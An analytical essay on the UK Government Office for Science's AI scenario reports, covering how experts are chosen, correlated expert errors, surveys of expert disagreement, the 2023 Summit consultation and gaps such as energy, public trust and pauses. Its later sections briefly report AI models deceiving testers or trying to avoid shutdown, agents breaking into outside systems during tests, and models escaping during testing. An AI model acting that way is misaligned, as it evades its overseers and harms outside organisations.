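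Experts from different fields could agree on every fact about an AI model and still write very different papers. If a ministry wants to know whether AI will replace accountants by 2030, a computer scientist will probably ask whether a model can prepare a set of accounts without errors. An economist may ask whether cheaper accounts would lead firms to buy more of them, in which case accountants could keep their jobs. A lawyer will want to know who is liable when the accounts are wrong.

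The Government Office for Science acknowledged that its 2023 paper emphasised technical matters and that more research from the behavioural and social sciences would complement it. The list of contributors included few social scientists, so this emphasis is unsurprising.

The 2026 revision weakly supports the same conclusion. At least two of its 16 outside experts, Korinek and Diane Coyle, are economists, compared with one of the 50 in 2023. The revision also made job losses a separate critical uncertainty. The office made this change after peer review but doesn't say which reviewer asked for it, and three years of public argument about AI and jobs might have led to it anyway.

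The Forecasting Research Institute put identical questions to four groups of experts and got mostly similar answers, which suggests that experts' disciplines matter less once the questions are set. A government that can consult only one economist should therefore involve her in choosing the questions, because much of what she could add is lost if she joins only when answers are collected.

### Framing a paper and reviewing it

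In 2023, outside experts helped build the scenario framework from scratch through workshops and a vote. In 2026, the Government Office for Science kept that framework and made what it calls "small adjustments" in response to reviewers. It separated job losses from adoption, moved constraints such as computing power to a different heading, and renamed several headings.

Although separating job losses doubled the number of possible scenarios, no reviewer's comment led the office to drop an uncertainty or start from a different set. The reviewers may have thought the framework was right. They may also have seen little point in proposing a new one to people who had nearly finished.

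The same person can have much more influence on one exercise than on another. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list of contributors shows what each person did. The office could mark each name as "workshop", "interview" or "draft only" in a few minutes.

### Why fifty experts may be worth three

Consulting more experts may not produce stronger evidence if those experts tend to make the same mistakes. GO-Science says that more than 70 experts informed its two 2023 papers, and many readers will find that more convincing than if ten had.

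When experts estimate a number, such as the year AI will reach some level, a standard statistical result gives the size of the effect. Let σ² be the variance of each expert's error, which measures how far the expert's estimate typically is from the truth.

1. If *n* experts make independent errors, the average of their answers has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Their mistakes partly cancel out, so more experts give a better answer.
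2. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out.
3. Setting this equal to σ²/*m* gives the number of independent experts, *m*, who would do equally well: *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Experts asked | Worth at *r* = 0 | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
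|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts is 0.3, 10 experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and 50 are equivalent to only 3.2. Going from 50 to 70 adds about 0.04. However many experts a government consults, the total cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Here that limit is 3.3.

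Adding experts from different fields helps far more than adding experts from the same field. Suppose a government asks five people from each of two fields, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each field and zero between fields. Each group of five is then as informative as 2.3 independent experts, and the ten together are as informative as 4.5, which is more than fifty people from one field would be. The real gain would be smaller, because fields are never completely independent when everyone reads the same news and looks at the same charts.

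The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that the organisers take a simple average, and that errors have no common bias. If every expert's date is five years too late, the average will be too, however many experts there are. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring the correlation would take a long record of forecasts with known outcomes. The 2022 forecasting tournament offers a hint that shared error matters for AI, since superforecasters and specialists both gave probabilities below 50% to all four of the highlighted AI results that then happened.

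The calculation doesn't apply when officials want a list of risks instead of a number. The fiftieth person consulted may agree with the other 49 about everything else and still be the only one who knows that a hospital's alarm system depends on a particular AI supplier.

### How the answers change with the group

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how far apart different groups of experts can be. It surveyed 111 people with some professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

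| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A government that consulted only the safety researchers would report that experts firmly reject the claim that the risks are overstated, while one that consulted only people from industry would report that experts mildly agree with it. The industry group also doubted most that existing methods could lead to AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in industry exaggerates. However, this group was made up of ordinary engineers and researchers, few of whom probably had to persuade investors.

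The groups in Field's survey are small. The breakdown by career fits a total of 86 people better than 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they may illustrate the referral problem. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded.

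Field found that respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent that may escape control. Those who knew less about safety research were more often in the first camp. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that AI can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may cause some of the scepticism about AI risk.

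The evidence for that is fairly weak. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. The correlations Field reports include one of only 0.23 between knowing about a central concept in safety research and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so either answer explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but officials shouldn't expect a good background paper to bring the two camps together.

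*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships, concludes that the disputes are mainly about causes and predictions and less about morals. It mentions an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts worked together for months but converged very little. If that is right, a government can't resolve the disagreement by holding a one-day meeting between the two sides. Events could eventually settle it, though, which wouldn't be true of a purely moral dispute. But podcast guests are also a selected group, and a host who invited more union officials might have heard more moral arguments.

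### Specialists and forecasters

Specialists often see more danger than skilled general forecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the specialists are probably too pessimistic. On its account, people who worry too much about catastrophes are more likely to make a career of studying them, and their work doesn't necessarily correct them, because the disasters rarely happen. It finds no similar reason why people who are too optimistic should enter forecasting tournaments and win. It also points out that the same people tended to rate very different catastrophes as likely, which looks more like temperament than knowledge. It adds that superforecasters' lack of specialist knowledge shouldn't explain the gap, because the two groups had already exchanged arguments.

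Superforecasters' record in tournaments may not carry over to AI. They earned their reputation mostly on short-term geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is usually right. Forecasters used to predicting little change may do badly in a field that changes fast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than specialists on the highlighted AI questions, which fits this explanation. But those questions were about capabilities, and a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

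A few outspoken people can also change a result substantially. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it below 1%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These four estimates describe slightly different events, but if LeCun's counts as 1% and Amodei's as 17.5%, their average is 34%, or 13% without Yampolskiy. Leaving him out only lowers the median from 19% to 17.5%, so the median is the safer summary for a small panel.

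### How the answers change with the wording

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave the full automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, and a minister could have heard either date, depending on which question an adviser quoted.

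The survey's findings on risk also change when others repeat them. The paper proposing an international agreement says that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Field writes that roughly 40% saw a chance of more than 10%, and leaves out the condition. The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" may be large, because many people answer such questions with round numbers such as 10%.

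Field's survey shows that two reasonable questions can give different impressions. Before reading anything, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They could do so consistently, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. A paper could make the field sound alarmed by quoting only the first figure, or divided by quoting only the second.

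### The dispute over the 2023 Summit

The most public argument about who gets consulted concerned the AI Safety Summit, for which the UK wrote its 2023 papers. Two days before the summit opened, trade unions and campaign groups published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, the letter had more than 100 signatories, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International and Mozilla.

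They complained that the people most affected by AI had been "marginalised" while the companies that build it helped to shape the rules. They also complained that the Summit concentrated on remote dangers when people were already being fired by algorithms or refused loans because of their postcode. The complaints are connected, because a union that represents dismissed workers would have put dismissal on the agenda.

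UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the Summit's organisers, attributed the short guest list to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. The places were to be split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The final list included 40 industry and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

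Some critics overstated the absence of civil society from the summit. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of comments from a defence think tank, Stephanie Hare called civil society "noticeably absent". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attendees, includes civil society bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The AI Now Institute was on the list and also signed the letter. Hare's more specific point was that labour unions, civil liberties groups, children's organisations and environmental groups were missing, and that research institutes can't stand in for them.

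The UK government answered that it had listened to many more people than it could invite to the summit. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions a ministerial roundtable with civil society groups. A later summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes 24 events with hundreds of participants and says that ministers attended most of the events.

These events did bring in views that were scarce in the evidence paper. Some participants thought that most practical uses of AI would rely on open-source models. Others warned that complicated rules would favour the technology giants over small firms. Participants also raised risks that don't come only from the most advanced models, such as deepfakes and discrimination. A common theme was the need for a shared assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risks. The Summit later commissioned one, although people outside these events had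 wanted it too.

The summary is only a partly convincing answer to the letter. The government named six partners for its public dialogue: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. None of them represents workers or people harmed by automated decisions. The government had also set the Summit's five objectives before most of the events, so participants were responding to its agenda. The summary could include a view that only one person held, so readers can't tell what most participants thought.

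How much the omission matters depends on the question. The TUC probably has little to add on whether the next model will be able to plan a month's work. But it knows a good deal about what employers do with the software they already have, which any forecast of job losses partly depends on. The evidence paper covered both AI capabilities and job losses, and its contributors were much better suited to assessing capabilities.

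### Choosing contributors more fairly

A government can issue an open call, inviting anyone qualified to apply, instead of relying on referrals. SAPEA called for nominations before its workshop in Brussels. But people with strong opinions and spare time are the most likely to apply, so an open call may replace the organisers' bias with the volunteers'. Surveys have the same weakness when few people reply, as in Field's survey, where nine in ten didn't.

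Quotas that reserve places for certain groups guarantee some variety, but only in the characteristics used to define the groups. A nationality quota doesn't ensure that economists are included, and a quota for academics could be filled from a single department. Quotas can also exclude people with rare knowledge, which is a real drawback when people at a few companies know the most.

Publishing the selection rules lets outsiders see who was left out and why, though it doesn't change who takes part. It is also the option that takes the least effort. The Government Office for Science criticised earlier surveys of AI experts for small samples and possible selection bias, and readers can't judge whether its own consultation did better without knowing how it chose contributors.

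Letting states nominate contributors makes governments more likely to accept the result and brings in countries that the organisers might have overlooked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* filled its advisory panel this way. However, a state may choose someone for their loyalty or seniority, and the organisers have little power to refuse.

The United Nations combines several of these methods in its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates from an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

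The limit on affiliations would have removed five of the seven people from Google DeepMind and three of the five from Edinburgh from the UK's 2023 list. Colleagues' errors are probably correlated, so the office would have lost less information by dropping these eight people than by dropping eight from different organisations.

The limit of two members per nationality is harder to defend for a panel assessing frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, yet the two countries can have only four members between them, a tenth of the panel. The UN has accepted less inside knowledge in return for a panel that more member states might trust. A national government that needs advice in six months has less reason to do the same. It could instead include experts from the laboratories, cap the number from any one laboratory, and report their answers separately from everyone else's.

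## What these exercises tend to leave out

Even a well-chosen group of experts has to leave some subjects out. The UK Government Office for Science wrote in its 2023 evidence paper that the work would benefit from more behavioural and social science, and from more on technology convergence (advances in one technology speeding up another), public trust and second-order effects such as energy use. Its 2026 scenarios include a longer list of limitations.

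### The two lists compared

The table combines both lists. For gaps the office first admitted in 2026, the last column shows how far the same report deals with them anyway.

| Gap | Admitted in | What the 2026 report contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural and social science | 2023 | A separate scale for job losses, and studies of why people avoid advice from AI | Partly repaired |
| Convergence with other technologies | 2023 | A named sub-uncertainty, but only robotics plays a part in the scenarios | Partly repaired |
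| Public trust and its effect on deployment | 2023 and 2026 | A sub-uncertainty on public sentiment, but no scenario where a backlash stops adoption | Partly repaired |
| Energy use and limits on computing power | 2023 and 2026 | Shortages that restrict the use of AI in several scenarios, but no figures for electricity | Partly repaired |
| Wider effects on society | 2026 | Passages under adoption and job losses, but no scale of their own | Partly repaired |
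| High capability with low adoption | 2026 | No scenario | Still missing |
| Job quality and security | 2026 | A few sentences | Partly repaired |
| Narrowness of time-horizon data | 2026 | A warning, but no equivalent measure for other kinds of work | Still missing |

The office has not fully repaired any of these gaps, and it admitted two of them, trust and energy, both times.

The new heading on technology convergence is mostly a new name for a sub-uncertainty that GO-Science's January 2024 report called "Developments in other technologies", so it is less of an improvement than it looks. The text under it covers quantum computing, neuroscience and engineering biology in one paragraph, and none of the five scenarios depends on a breakthrough in any of them.

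The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios cover society less systematically than its 2024 report, which gave every scenario a section on its wider social, economic, technological and environmental context. The 2026 scenarios have no such section. They mention some social effects, such as young people who depend on AI companions for friendship and romance, but only in Slow Burn and Take-Off. The office warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them, but an education official who read only the two middle scenarios would find nothing about companions.

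The lack of a scenario with high capability and low adoption is also new. Unpredictable Advanced AI had this combination until the office merged it into Take-Off. In the new set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office listed this gap as a limitation in 2026, although its own earlier work had covered it.

### Why these subjects were left out

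Short deadlines help explain why the office knew so little about public trust. A survey can measure whether people like AI, but finding out what would make them accept it in a hospital or a court takes longer. The workshops for the first scenarios, with 32 participants, were too small and rushed to do this. The 2026 revision had no summit deadline, so haste doesn't explain why the office describes no new public engagement for it.

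Few of the contributors were social scientists, which probably explains the weak coverage of society. Reviewers did get a separate scale added for job losses, but nobody seems to have made an equally successful case for loneliness, education or inequality.

**Reliance on developers' publications** affects what the office can learn. The 2026 reference list includes 11 publications by Anthropic, one of which is the source for the statement that 99% of AI adoption is for computer-based tasks. Anthropic's data describe people who use its models, which run on computers, so a very high figure was almost inevitable. The data also can't show why other people don't use AI, or whether users' jobs have become better or worse.

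The Government Office for Science writes that China's capacity to produce energy will probably give it an advantage in the long run. Its source is an essay on building AI infrastructure by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He may be right, but his company needs a great deal of electricity and benefits if Western governments worry about falling behind.

**The policy-off rule** makes trust and energy hard to cover properly. Angry voters can boycott a product or elect politicians who restrict it, but the office can't include new restrictions by the UK government. In the Transformation Economy scenario, high energy prices and planning constraints hold back British data centres. The government has a lot of influence over both, so the scenario describes what happens if it does nothing about them.

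The combination is missing because the office treats the scales as linked. It generally assumes that more capable AI is more reliable, that people trust reliable AI, and that they therefore use it more. This is reasonable on average, but plans also need testing against the exceptions.

### Electricity and data centres

In its first scenarios, in the 2024 report, GO-Science treated energy mainly as an environmental problem that might influence how companies develop AI. By 2026, it also treated energy as a limit on how much AI people could use. In the Augmented Growth scenario, demand has outgrown the electricity grid and the supply of data centres, so organisations have to choose where to deploy AI.

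So far, the omission seems to have done little harm to the office's predictions about capability. Frontier models kept improving, and companies kept paying for more computing power. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the major listed technology companies grew by more than 70% in a year, and that external funding for AI companies grew by 40% in 2024 and over 200% in 2025. Developers made rapid progress even if limited electricity was already holding them back.

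Money can't always buy electricity quickly, because a new power line or power station can take years to build. The OECD's review of AI progress cited an estimate that electricity would begin to limit the largest training runs in about 2030. The scenarios describe that same year, so electricity could be a major constraint by then, even though it hardly mattered in 2023.

The 2026 report would not help an official judge this, because it contains figures for chips, training data and investment but none for how much electricity AI uses now or might need in 2030. One of its estimates of computing power is also hard to reconcile with the trend it is based on. The office writes that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020, and that "in line with this trend" clusters could be up to about 20 times more powerful by 2028 than today.

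At one doubling every ten months, a 20-fold increase takes about 43 months. Counting from publication in June 2026, the trend would reach that level in early 2030. By the end of 2028, it would give only an eightfold increase. The estimate probably started from 2025, and nobody adjusted it. An energy planner who took the estimate literally would expect up to two and a half times as much computing power per cluster as the trend implies.

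Better chips would provide some of that growth without using more electricity, so the error in the estimated power needed would be smaller, but readers can't work out from the report how much smaller. The office sensibly recommends more modelling of these limits, but it assumes continued exponential growth in computing power in its high-adoption scenarios. A department can therefore use those scenarios to consider what it would do with abundant AI, but not to find out whether Britain will have the electricity to run it.

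### Business adoption and capability

Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than the technology has improved. The Government Office for Science reports that the share of UK businesses using AI more than doubled between late 2023 and 2026, but only to about one in four. In those firms, fewer than a third of employees use it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than one worker in 12 would use AI. The true share is probably higher because large firms are more likely to use AI.

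Over roughly the same period, the length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time grew about 180-fold. A big jump in capability therefore need not produce a similar jump in adoption within two years, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a share of firms can't exceed 100%.

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than businesses. The office calculates that after ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users, its user base grew more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions did after reaching the same number. Yet the office rates consumer and business adoption on a single scale. A score of 3 could describe a country where everyone uses a chatbot at home but few employers have changed how they work, or the reverse. The first case would matter more to a regulator of online services, and the second to the Treasury.

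Firms have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to old databases, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, which takes far longer than the minute an employee needs to try a chatbot. The benefits are also uncertain. Studies of particular tasks and occupations have found productivity gains of up to 56%, but the office says it is unclear whether and when such gains will appear across whole firms or the economy.

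Some evidence points to faster adoption. OpenAI's business customers increased from 2 million to 3 million between February and June 2025. In Augmented Growth, around half of UK businesses have adopted AI by 2030. That is about double the 2026 level, and at the recent pace businesses would reach it before 2030.

Counting the firms that use AI can make adoption look deeper than it is. A law firm where two people use AI to tidy up emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Anthropic's research, which the office cites, finds that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do.

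The omission therefore matters most for plans that depend on money arriving by a certain date. The office expects AI to become the main source of growth in UK productivity. Suppose the Treasury plans its spending on that basis, and by 2030 AI can do most remote work but most firms still use it only for drafting and search. Tax revenue would be lower than planned, even though the forecast of AI's capability was right. None of the five scenarios covers this case. Slow Burn comes closest, but in that scenario the technology itself is weaker, so officials might wrongly conclude that better models would solve the problem.

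### Public opinion and deployment

In its 2024 report, GO-Science compared public opinion of AI with the UK's reaction to genetically modified crops. Many people in the UK turned against the crops in the 1990s, which is one reason farmers there have used them less than farmers in some other countries. GO-Science thought no such hostility had developed towards AI. People were mostly curious about it, and smaller, roughly equal numbers were excited or worried. In one survey, 43% thought its risks and benefits were equal.

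The Government Office for Science's 2026 description of public opinion is similar but puts more emphasis on regulation. The office reports that people see benefits for healthcare and crime prevention, fear job losses and misinformation, and strongly support safeguards. Most Britons think regulation is not keeping up. The surveys asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that opinion has hardened.

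People's worries about AI do not seem to have reduced their use of it much. The growth of ChatGPT is the obvious example. Some organisations are also giving AI more freedom. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI take actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data.

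Other research suggests more resistance to AI. In one study the office cites, 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even if they rated the AI's advice as better. Another found that people would accept self-driving vehicles only if these were considerably safer than human drivers. These results can be consistent with the growth of ChatGPT, since someone may prefer a doctor and still ask a chatbot at midnight, when no doctor is available.

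The effect of public opinion probably depends on who makes the decision. A bank can let AI move money between accounts without asking its customers. A hospital that wants AI to choose treatments needs patients to agree, and a minister who wants AI to decide benefit claims has to defend it in Parliament. The office gives no figures for projects that organisations cancelled or delayed because of public opposition, which would be the most direct evidence. Without those figures, nobody can say with much confidence whether neglecting trust has made the scenarios less accurate.

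The treatment of trust is inconsistent. When discussing limitations, the Government Office for Science writes that trust could be among the most important factors determining adoption. But in an annex, it says that neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the events described in any of the five scenarios. This is odd in Transformation Economy, where large protests take place and AI is the decisive political issue, yet adoption has the highest possible score. That could happen for a few years if firms had enough to gain. No scenario shows what would happen if the protesters won, so a department that wants to know has to write its own.

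### Gaps that neither list mentions

**Voluntary pauses.** GO-Science listed four developments that could make the current approach to AI falter, but did not include a company's own decision to stop. All four concerned inputs, returns to scale or demand. The 2024 report does, however, describe an open letter from March 2023 in which prominent experts and entrepreneurs called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. GO-Science also noted that many people wanted slower progress so that regulators could catch up.

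The 2026 scenarios don't include such a decision either. In them, progress slows because computing power or data runs short, existing model designs reach their limits, or a war disrupts supplies. The closest case is in Take-Off, where the public gets the leading systems months after the American government does, but development continues at full speed. Between July and September 2026, several leading developers paused some of their training or delayed a model because of safety concerns.

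Short pauses of this kind would hardly change the outlook for 2030. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, a one-month pause leaves it about 21% shorter than it would have been. A year-long pause would leave it at one-sixteenth of what it would have been, but only if every leading developer took part. Pauses would cause a more immediate problem for organisations that had planned to use a particular model by a particular date. A health service that has timed a new booking system for the next release would need to know what to do if the developer postponed that release indefinitely.

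**Accidents during testing.** The scenarios include many accidents, such as the service outages that rogue systems cause in Open Frontier, but none in which a model harms outsiders while its developer is still testing it. The 2026 report discusses tests in which models deceived people or tried to avoid being shut down, but in these examples testing lets researchers discover a danger before it causes harm. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests.

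This omission could lead officials to approve the wrong safeguard. Suppose a new law requires every advanced model to pass an inspection before its release. The law might prevent much of the harm in the scenarios, because that harm comes from systems that have already been released. It would not stop a model from escaping during a test before the inspection. Officials would also need rules for testing, such as how developers must isolate the model and whom they must tell if it escapes. GO-Science had mentioned some controls that apply before release, including a duty to report large training runs, so it could have considered rules for testing too.

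The office does cover countries without a frontier developer, though mainly from a British point of view. One of its key findings is that these countries will depend on partnerships and access to other countries' technology. In the Transformation Economy scenario, they lose some of their freedom to make policy because the US can influence whether they get the best systems. In Take-Off, the UK and other middle powers can't compete and lose global influence.

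The scenarios contain much less about poorer countries. If British firms replace customer service staff with AI, for example, some of the lost jobs will be in countries that sell those services to the UK. Governments there could face high unemployment without the tax revenue or AI industry to help them respond. The Government Office for Science hopes other governments will find the scenarios useful, but it wrote them to support British policy, so it had good reason to concentrate on the UK. The Foreign Office, which took part in the workshops, might still have wanted to know where AI could cause instability abroad.

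### How much a usable report can include

GO-Science has given a reasonable explanation for these omissions. It wrote in 2023 that describing every use, misuse and impact in every scenario would make the text unwieldy, and in its 2024 report that scenarios with so much detail would no longer be useful to policymakers.

The method also becomes harder to use as the list grows. With six uncertainties, experts already have 60 pairs of outcomes to check. Adding separate scales for energy, public trust and social effects would raise the number of pairs to 144 and the number of combinations from 64 to 512. Experts would have to spend more than twice as long on the checks or give each one less thought. The office would still need to reduce the result to about five scenarios that officials could remember.

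But the office could cover several of the missing subjects without adding a scale by bringing back the "wildcards" from its 2024 report. These were radical events that GO-Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030. The report described ten of them in a short paragraph each, two for every critical uncertainty. In one, a leak gives the public unrestricted access to frontier models. In another, a movement of people refuses AI services to protect their privacy and independence. Planners could have used that second wildcard as a simple test of how a plan would handle a loss of trust.

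The 2026 report has no wildcards. It still recommends that officials test their plans against shocks, but it gives only three examples, none of which concerns energy, a pause or an accident during testing. The office could describe those missing shocks in half a page, and departments could ignore any that don't affect them.

Wildcards describe sudden events, so they are less suitable for high capability with low adoption, which would be a lasting condition and needs a full scenario. The quickest way to make one would be to lower adoption in the Augmented Growth scenario from 4 to 2, keep capability the same, and work out how much of the economic boom remains.
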